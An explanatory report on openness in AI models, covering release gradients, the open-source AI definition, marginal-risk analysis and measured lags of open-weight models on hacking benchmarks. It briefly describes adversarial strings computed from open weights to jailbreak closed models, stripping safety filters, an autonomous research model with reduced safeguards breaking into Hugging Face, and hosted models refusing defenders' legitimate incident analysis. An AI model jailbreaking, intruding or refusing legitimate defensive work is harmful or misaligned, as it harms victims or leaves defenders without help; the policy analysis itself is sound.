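# Openness in AI: how it spreads capabilities and copies vulnerabilities

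## What can be open in an AI system?

Openness in artificial intelligence is the degree to which people outside the organisation that built a system may obtain, inspect, change and share its parts. The idea comes from open-source software, where a programmer with the source code and a suitable licence had nearly everything. AI systems have more parts, and developers share them very unevenly. OpenAI lets the public use its leading GPT models but keeps them on servers it controls. Meta has let people download its Llama models but has kept the training data private. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle) publishes its Olmo models together with the data. Llama and Olmo are both called "open" models, so readers can tell little from the word alone about which parts a developer has shared.

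### What a developer makes

The core of a modern AI model is an enormous collection of numbers called weights. A language model turns input text into output text through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The model's architecture is the plan of this calculation, including how many layers it has and what feeds into what. To set the weights, the developer starts with arbitrary values, feeds the model a vast quantity of text, and has a training program adjust the values a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. Everything the model has learned, including its prose style and its knowledge of chemistry, ends up in the weights. Reading an AI model's source code therefore reveals much less than reading a spreadsheet program's, because the code lays out the calculation but the model's behaviour comes mostly from the weights.

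*Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 Wisconsin Law Review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides a model's life into training and inference. During training, the training code runs on specialised chips and turns data into weights. Inference happens each time somebody uses the finished model. The operator's software puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language, in front of the user's message. Filters check the message, the inference code runs the model on it, more filters may check the answer, and the operator's computers keep a log. The system prompt can have a large effect on the model's answers. In 2025 xAI used it to tell its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

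Developers also write documentation, including technical reports and short "model cards" that give a model's intended uses and test results. They build safeguards to limit harmful use as well. Some safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters and staff who check the logs for abuse. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the developer's filters or monitoring.

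### From base model to product

Training a large model from scratch costs more than most organisations can pay, so they start with a model that someone else has released. This is called the base model, and the model they make from it is called a derivative model.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on new data to change its behaviour or skills. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of an engineer who trains a general-purpose model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in that style. This takes far less data and computing than the original training. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, usually by storing each weight less precisely. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, fills at least 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, and 405 gigabytes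 at 8 bits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is typically smaller and learns to imitate the teacher at a fraction of the running cost. Because the student learns from outputs, distillation does not strictly require the teacher's weights.

Such a chain began in August 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.ai posted the weights of its model *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, on the same site, offers a compressed derivative with the commands for starting it on a Mac, Linux or Windows machine. A software firm could fine-tune that file on company documents, add a system prompt and a chat window, and sell the result to customers who have never heard of Z.ai. An existing example is Nextcloud, a collaboration platform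 whose users include Germany's federal government. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* reports that Nextcloud chose Olmo 3 as a model that organisations can run on their own infrastructure.

Someone who has only a model's weights can adjust the finished model, but retraining it from the beginning takes the original data and code. Nobel and colleagues compare a trained model to a cake, because nobody can take a cake apart and confidently recover every ingredient and the baking method. Distillation can pass much of a model's skill to a student model with a different architecture, so their essay goes slightly too far when it concludes that a change of architecture is also out of reach. Even so, the student's makers get only the original model's behaviour, not the data and code used to train it.

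### One scale, or several

Early attempts to describe openness placed systems on a single scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out six levels of access, drawing on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. At the first level, nobody outside the developer has access to the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. The second is staged release, which OpenAI used in 2019 when it published its model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the risks along the way. The third is hosted access, where people use the model through a website or an app, and the fourth is access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. At the fifth level, the model can be downloaded. At the sixth, the system is fully open and its developers publish every component, as with EleutherAI's GPT-J.

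The main difference along this line is how much control the developer keeps. A developer that hosts its model can see who is using it, restrict what they do and cut them off. With a downloadable model it can do none of this reliably, and users can switch off the content filters. A hosted model can also become downloadable without the developer intending it. Stability AI at first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after twelve days.

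The single scale still works as a rough ordering of who can shut a system off, but it describes less well what outsiders have. Staged release is a timetable rather than an amount of access, so it doesn't fit with the other levels. "Downloadable" covers every model whose weights are released but whose developer holds something back, whether one dataset or everything except the weights. Some systems also belong at two levels at once. For example, Anthropic keeps its Claude models' weights secret but publishes their system prompts. Solaiman acknowledged at the time that the gradient could not capture all the details of a system's components.

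Nobel and colleagues start from the components instead. They count eight: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each has its own range from closed to open, an arrangement they call "differential openness". A developer can therefore publish a model's weights and keep its data secret, and their survey of ten prominent models suggests that this is the normal case. Six of the ten had public weights. Of those six, only Nvidia's Nemotron 4 came with its training code and even part of its training data, while Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 carried restrictive licences. None of the ten came with public running logs or performance records. (The survey counted a component as private when a search of the places where developers usually publish turned up nothing.)

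The components also constrain one another. An open application that depends on a closed model is only as inspectable as that model, and public weights are of little use to somebody without the chips to run them. Hardware fits awkwardly in the eight-part list, because chips and electricity are limited, while a file of weights can be shared with any number of people. "Open" hardware here means something closer to affordable hardware. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether a given person can use it. In early 2025 they estimated that the chips for running Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more. GPT-4, a closed model, required only an account and a fee for each request, so it was more accessible to most people.

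### The open-source definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, took a different approach in 2024 with its Open Source AI Definition, which a system either meets or fails. To meet it, a system must be free for anyone to use for any purpose without asking permission, study, modify, and share with or without changes. Releasing the weights and other learned settings is not enough to make those freedoms practical, so the developer must also provide the complete code for training and running the system and "data information", all on suitable terms.

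A developer can meet the definition's data requirement without releasing all of its training data. It must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, and list the public and purchasable datasets and where to get them. A developer that trained on confidential medical records, for example, could meet the requirement by describing them fully without releasing them. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a companion explanation, summarizes the requirement as all the data that a developer can legally share. Nobel and colleagues' survey table lists it only as "Permissive License", which makes it look stricter than it is. Ai2 holds itself to a higher standard in *Olmo 3*, where "fully open" means that the training data, code and weights are all public.

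Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source programme offices, list Olmo and the research suite Pythia among the models that pass. Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite do not pass. Llama shows two separate ways to fail. Nobel and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 with the Initiative's older definition for software and found that the model's licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and banned a list of uses. Meta could fix most of that by rewriting the licence, but new wording would not supply the missing training data. Meta still calls the models open source.

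### Three releases compared

The table compares three models. Anthropic's Claude 4 is closed, DeepSeek's R1 has public weights but its training data is not public, and Ai2's Olmo 3 is fully open.

| | Claude 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Customers whom Anthropic accepts, through its service or a licensed host | Anyone with the hardware, businesses included | Anyone; the smaller models run on a laptop |
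| What can outsiders inspect? | Its answers, and what Anthropic chooses to publish, such as system prompts | Weights, architecture and inference code | All of that, plus training data, training code, logs and intermediate versions |
| Who can change it? | Only Anthropic can alter the weights | Anyone can fine-tune, compress or distil it; only DeepSeek can repeat the training | Anyone can do the same, and can also rerun or redirect the training |
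| Who can redistribute it? | Nobody without Anthropic's agreement | Anyone, changed or unchanged (MIT licence) | Anyone, changed or unchanged (Apache 2.0 licence) |
| Who can withdraw it? | Anthropic, at any time | Nobody; DeepSeek can delete only its own copy | Nobody; Ai2 can delete only its own copy |

R1 and Olmo 3 are nearly alike on use, redistribution and withdrawal, but differ on inspection and change. Publishing the weights determines the first three, while publishing the data and training code determines how far an outsider can find out why the model behaves as it does or rebuild it differently. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training, let a researcher see when a model developed a skill or a bad habit. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announces five small models with 1,707 checkpoints between them. The smallest model's main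 training phase takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, so a university laboratory could plausibly repeat it.

The R1 column largely reflects the model's MIT licence, which asks for little beyond attribution. DeepSeek's release page also explicitly permits commercial use, modification and distillation. Other developers attach conditions. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before it offers the model to others as a service (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). Z.ai released the sister model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, under the plain MIT licence. Hardware also limits the first row, because running the larger model takes at least 217 gigabytes, many times what an ordinary laptop has (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

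### Openness as a parameter

In the general scientific sense, a parameter is a quantity that someone can set to change how a system behaves, such as the interest rate in an economy. People who build AI models also use the word for a model's weights, so a "32-billion-parameter model" has 32 billion numbers inside it. Openness is a parameter only in the general sense. It changes the behaviour of a system made up of all AI models and the people who build, copy, attack and repair them.

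A developer can choose how open to make each component of an AI system separately. These choices can also vary by product, as at Google, which keeps Gemini's weights closed but publishes Gemma's. A developer can publish weights it once kept secret, but it cannot recall copies that others have made. Developers also don't control the openness of every component. A government that restricts exports of advanced chips limits what a foreign laboratory can do with freely downloadable weights, and a copyright lawsuit gives other developers a reason not to disclose their training data.

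## Why is openness neither good nor bad in itself?

Openness changes who can use, modify, and inspect an AI system, and whether anybody can recall it. Each of these changes helps people with good aims and people with bad ones. Whether a release does more good than harm therefore depends on what the model can do, what people could already do without it, and how quickly the people under threat can defend themselves.

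The argument depends mostly on the claim that each change openness brings can both help and harm, and the evidence for that claim is fairly good. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) trace the benefits and risks of open-weight models to the same few properties. Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model for a language its developer neglected, and anybody can use the same method to train away its refusals. A hospital can keep patient records on site by running the model on its own computers, but the developer can't see what a fraudster does with another copy. Companies retire closed models, which often makes it impossible to rerun an old experiment on exactly the same model. Scientists can do this with an open model because copies stay in circulation, but copies of a dangerous model do too.

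Inspecting a model's weights can also help both developers and attackers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers who used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, which are closed models. Developers learned of a weakness from this work, and attackers learned how to exploit it.

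CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that people who share a priority can still disagree about open models. Among those who care most about safety, some want open models because more people can look for flaws, while others oppose them because more people can remove the safeguards.

### Harm the deployer wants and harm it doesn't

In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency divides the harms from open models into two kinds, based on whether the deployer (whoever runs the model) intends them. Some deployers want the harm and use a model to attack computer networks or to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Others would prevent the harm if they could, such as a power company whose model has a security hole.

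When a deployer intends harm, openness provides the capability without the developer's controls. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. CISA expects malicious deployers to get round many such protections, so it also considers other defences. Developers can leave some material out of the training data, society can support victims, and software makers can write programs that resist common attacks, whether a person or a model launches them.

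When a flaw causes harm that nobody wants, the deployer has every reason to install a fix. Openness spreads the flaw with each copy of the model, but it also lets outsiders search for it. CISA warns that this search is limited without the training data. A developer that publishes only its weights therefore accepts most of the misuse risk and gives up part of the benefit of inspection.

The two kinds of harm can be hard to tell apart. Updates to ordinary software usually make it work better, but safety updates to a model often remove an ability. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who use an image generator to make nude art. They mean no harm but have a reason to keep the old version.

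### Marginal risk

Many harms that people attribute to open models were possible before those models existed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and other tools already allow. In early 2024, they tried their six-step method on two threats.

| Step | Finding security holes in software | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
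| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states automate the search | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools, including "fuzzers" that feed a program odd inputs until it fails | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting bugs, defenders' own searches | Social media platforms can take images down |
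| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Fine-tuned models let non-experts target a specific person, with documented victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models, and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone or laptop, so containing them is not feasible |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | Safeguards on future models won't affect the ones already released |

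They judged the marginal risk low for finding security holes and considerable for sexual images. The low rating depended on the assumptions in the last row, which the release of GLM-5.3 tested in 2026.

A dispute about biological weapons shows why the comparison matters. In October 2023, MIT researchers examined what someone who wanted to make a pandemic pathogen could learn from open language models, and recommended that policymakers avoid the spread of model weights. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of the Kapoor paper, points out that the researchers did not compare the models with a web search. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison and found that people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. Their experiments show why a baseline is needed, but they are a poor guide to the present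 danger because the models they used were far weaker than those of 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They acknowledge that their framework can't be used alone to decide whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and that it covers only risks somebody has already thought of.

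### Attack and defence

Opinions diverge most on the fifth step, ease of defence. In ordinary software, openness has a good record. According to CISA, security specialists generally agree that publishing tools useful for both attack and defence does more good than harm, partly because many attackers would get the tools anyway.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge themselves or can't apply it. It helps defenders more if many people will work on a fix, a good fix exists, and the fix is easy to distribute. Software meets nearly all these conditions. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own, and a programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users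 through automatic updates. Mechanical locks do badly on the same conditions. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Many uses of AI look more like the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no programmer can patch. Seger and colleagues add that developers don't understand the inner workings of models well enough to locate the source of many failures, that their fixes tend to be partial, and that they can't make downstream users install them. Seger and colleagues conclude that openness may help attackers more than defenders when models are highly capable, but they call this tentative because it will vary with the model, the use and the components released.

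Later evidence leans the same way but is limited. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts expected AI to favour cyberattackers in the short term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a single study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

In July 2026, an open-weight model helped investigate a break-in at Hugging Face that was carried out mainly by a closed model. An autonomous agent had compromised part of the company's systems, and the response team asked commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. OpenAI later identified the main attacker as an internal research model that it had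 been running with reduced safeguards. Commey (2026), who recounts the incident in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cautions that it does not show that releasing weights would have prevented the attack.

Defenders also need more than the model itself. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace the fee for a hosted model with the costs of computing, engineering and checking. A cheap model that reports many flaws that don't exist can make repairs more expensive.

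Commey gives a formula for how much a group gains from a model's release. Suppose a group without access to the model would get an equivalent elsewhere, by building, buying or stealing one, at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that it still has no equivalent after t years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to the group, releasing the model adds q × e^(−λt) to what the group can expect to have by then. Over one year, with q equal to 1 for both sides and a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders. If the rates were swapped, the gains would be too. In both cases, amateur criminals gain nearly the full q because they have almost no other route to the capability.

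Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of cases, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions for illustration, so these percentages are not the odds that each policy is best. With wider ranges, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases. Plausible changes in the assumptions can therefore change which policy is best.

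### An invented example

Suppose a release brings benefits worth 100. Existing tools allow harm of 40. After the release, harm will be 60 if defenders use the model too, and 180 if they don't.

| | Defenders use the model | Defenders don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 | 100 |
| Harm after release | 60 | 180 |
| Harm without release | 40 | 40 |
| Marginal harm | 20 | 140 |
| Net effect | +80 | −40 |

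The model and its licence are the same in both columns. If the developer doesn't know which column applies, the expected benefit of release equals the expected harm when there is a one-in-three chance that defenders use the model.

Suppose a rival has already released a similar model, so that harm without the release is 150 instead of 40. If defenders use neither model, the marginal harm falls from 140 to 30 and the net effect rises from −40 to +70. Total harm after the release is still 180, so the release looks better only because harm without it is higher.

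In practice, the main weakness of marginal risk is that it can let a company relax its own precautions when a rival has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic and OpenAI, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. The usual justification is that total risk would hardly change. Williams and colleagues answer that this fails if more users mean more accidents, or if people can do more damage with two models together than with either alone. Small increases in risk can also accumulate unnoticed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses a relative standard, defining its "Limited" cyber-risk rating partly by comparison with similar open-weight models.

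*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to marginal risk arguments on moral grounds. It argues that a laboratory that might leak a pandemic virus is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. A commenter gives an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With only two developers it is about 86%, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk.

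Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That question is better for setting a norm or a law. A developer deciding on a single release still needs to know what the release adds, but it should also report the total. One way to do this is to compare the release with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, as well as with one that moves as technology advances. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

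### The short run and the long run

Whether openness is good or bad can also depend on the time frame. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote mainly about publishing code and research, before the debate turned to model weights. He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run, because copying software costs almost nothing and more people could use existing techniques sooner.

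Bostrom was much less sure about the long run, by which he meant the approach of AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. In a close race, a leader that takes six more months to make its system safe, or adopts a safety measure that makes the system slower, would lose its lead to a less careful developer. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom doubted that a larger number of AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from shared code might have the same flaw.

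He thought sharing safety techniques and being frank about goals were good on most views, while sharing code and capabilities was riskier. He also noted that the verdict depends partly on ethics. Two people could agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether it was good, because someone who gives priority to people alive today has more reason to want the benefits early than someone who counts all future generations equally.

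### Two rival views

The free software movement holds that openness is valuable regardless of its effects. In *Why Open Source misses the point of Free Software*, Richard Stallman argues that users are entitled to run, study, change and redistribute their software. In the version on the GNU Project's website, he calls free software "an ethical imperative" and contrasts it with open source, whose supporters mostly argue that it makes software better. On this view, harmful releases don't prove that openness is worthless, any more than harmful speeches prove that free speech is.

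One can reply that other people have claims too. A woman whose neighbour fine-tunes an image model on her photographs gets nothing from his freedom to modify it. Stallman himself defends the freedoms partly because he thinks they promote sharing and cooperation. The GNU Project's *Essays and Articles* page calls for freedom to use software "in all the ways that are socially useful", which leaves room to object to other uses. But a supporter of free software can accept all this and still hold that withholding a model wrongs its users a little, even when withholding is justified. The cost-benefit argument can't refute this, because it can count users' freedom as a benefit of every release but can't show that the benefit is zero.

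Others hold that nobody should release the weights of a model above some level of danger, whatever the benefits, because a release cannot be undone. Seger and colleagues come close to this view when they say some highly capable models will be too risky to open, "at least initially", but they get there by weighing risks against benefits. One objection is that danger depends on what is already available. Commey points out that if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one leaves the state as strong as before and may deprive defenders of a tool. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* counters that availability is a matter of degree. A US ban on models that fail safety tests would keep them off the big hosting sites and cloud companies' services, and so away from most ordinary users, though it could not easily reach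 offshore facilities.

The better argument for a danger limit is based on uncertainty. If the developer in the invented example thinks defenders are equally likely to use the model or not, releasing now has an expected value of +20. If the developer can wait to learn which is true and release only in the good case, the expected value is +40. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay loses less than 20 in value. It has this advantage only because a release can't be undone. If the bad case could be a catastrophe instead of −40, the case for waiting would be very strong.

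That supports a firm limit for models whose worst effects nobody can estimate, but not one that applies "whatever the benefits", because some of the benefits are protection against the same danger. In the example, defenders who use the model reduce the harm from 180 to 60, and a rule that ignores benefits would leave out that reduction. A danger limit also gives no reason to withhold a small translation model.

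### Is "neutral in itself" a real claim?

Calling openness "neutral" can mean that it has no value apart from its effects. That is a substantive moral claim, and the arguments against Stallman's position do not refute it. It can also mean that openness alone doesn't determine whether a release does more good than harm. This is a claim about the world, and it is better supported. It would be false if every realistic release did more good than harm, or if every one did more harm than good, but Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions about the two threats they examined. Their findings undermine "always release" and "never release" as general rules, though two cases are far too few to establish which outcome is more common.

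The good and bad effects of openness in AI come from the same properties, so a developer has no reliable way to publish weights that people can adapt to a new language but not to fraud. "Conditional" describes openness somewhat more accurately than "neutral", because openness tends to make mistakes harder to reverse and to give the most to people who can use a capability but could not have obtained it otherwise.

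## How quickly do capabilities reach open models?

A new AI capability usually appears in a closed model first and reaches everyone else in two steps. First, another developer has to build an open-weight model that can do the same thing, which by most recent estimates takes between two months and most of a year. Then people have to get that model running, which takes minutes if they pay a company to host it. To run the largest open models themselves, they need far more memory than a home computer has.

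### How capabilities leave a closed laboratory

A developer that keeps its weights secret still reveals a lot, because it publishes some of its methods, its staff talk and change jobs, and anyone can see what its products do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one leading laboratory makes an advance, and the others work out what it did and reproduce it in their own models.

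Reasoning models went through this cycle quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Rivals already had hints of this direction from OpenAI's papers and hires, and by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer. DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek may have discovered some of R1's methods itself, but outsiders can't easily tell copying from independent invention when many laboratories are working on the same idea.

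Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks open developers probably do much of their catching up through a shortcut, constantly distilling the strongest closed models. But Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Closed developers also try to block distillation. Anthropic sealed off Claude's reasoning for this purpose in October 2026, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold*.

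People carry ideas between laboratories too. Lambert describes Silicon Valley engineers who chat with friends about their employers' latest technical secrets, and Chinese laboratories that deliberately build on one another's work. None of the estimates below separates these routes, so a closed developer can't use them to work out how much time it would gain by blocking one.

### Measuring the lag

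To find an open model's capability lag, take the date on which its weights became public and subtract the date on which a closed model first did at least as well on the same test:

*lag = R − F(s)*

R is the open model's release date, s is its score, and F(s) is the date of the first closed model to score s or more.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking skills of open-weight and frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a security hole or breaking a cipher. A technically trained person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2,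 from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels of difficulty. That is a lag of about 4 months, or 4.3 according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

The second kind of test is a long attack on a simulated network. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps that an attacker must complete in order, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under 7 months.

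AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning over long stretches rather than from lacking the hacking skill for the next step. The other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was 5 months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months old and had never been the best closed model at hacking, so by the formula its lag there was at least 7 months.

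AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025, so open models seem to have narrowed the gap in this field. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

The formula only counts gaps that an open model has already closed. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. No open model had matched them by July, so they didn't affect the figure of 4 to 7 months. AISI warned that the figure did not predict how long a match would take. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was also strong at building complete attacks unaided (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

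### Why the estimates differ

Several other groups have estimated the lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a general index. It also has a separate index for hacking, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on task length, measured as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Lyptus Research applied the same measure to hacking, in a study The Decoder reported on. Raschka (2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

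| Estimate | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture photographs | About 7 months |
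| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Roughly 2 to 6 months for several leading models |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because open models are further behind in some skills than in others. The same lag also means a larger difference in ability when closed models are improving faster. In Mozilla's data, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

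Much of the rest comes from method, and the most important factor may be whether the test questions are public. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on close imitations, and so raise a model's score more than its general ability. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. Private tests may understate open models' abilities, because testers often keep the questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse than it should.

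Researchers also disagree about what counts as matching a closed model. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Cloutier and colleagues start from o1-preview too but get 8.5 months, because the first R1 scored 12 points below it on their tests and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an update in May 2025.

The lag also depends on the day on which the count stops. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the closed model was 93 days old. Raschka reports both numbers, the first as the lag by the formula and the second as how far behind a user of open models was on 3 December. Epoch's hacking estimate seems to be of the second kind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open model of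 late October, GLM-5.3, with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", but GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August. If the count stopped at their release, the lag would be nearer 4 or 5 months, close to AISI's result on short tasks.

Small errors in a score can also change the estimated lag by months. In Epoch's May 2026 data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, with an uncertainty range from about 148 to 157. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.4, which was one month older. Some errors probably affect all models alike and cancel out, but the lag for a single model is still a rough estimate. Averages over many models and tests are more reliable.

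All these estimates compare publicly available models, and closed developers have better ones in private. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. If a closed developer waited 114 days to release a model, and an open model matched it 95 days later, the open model would be about seven months behind what the closed developer had internally. Open developers also take time to release their models, so the difference in technical progress would be somewhat smaller.

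### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras, choose the tests that mattered most in each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. But three eras are very few to base a trend on. The conclusion also depends on starting the current era with Opus 4.5, because the drop from 8.5 months to GPT-5.2's 6 is much less than half.

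*Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) shows how a single index can mislead. Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, the best open model was still clearly behind. Raschka's figure of 93 days came from a different index by the same company.

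Lambert also doesn't think the lag is narrowing, and expects the best open models to stay 6 to 9 months behind. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch's general estimates of the lag rose slightly, from 3 months to 4, while AISI's fell, but only for hacking.

These results best fit a lag that has changed little overall since early 2025 but has shrunk for some skills. Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding, because developers can train on large amounts of public code and check the model's answers automatically. Hacking has some of the same advantages, since a computer can check whether an attack worked. This may be why AISI found the lag shrinking in hacking, though AISI didn't test that explanation.

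The lag could still grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term course depends more on money than on ability. Closed developers may also be able to train directly on feedback from their many users, which developers who only publish weights don't receive.

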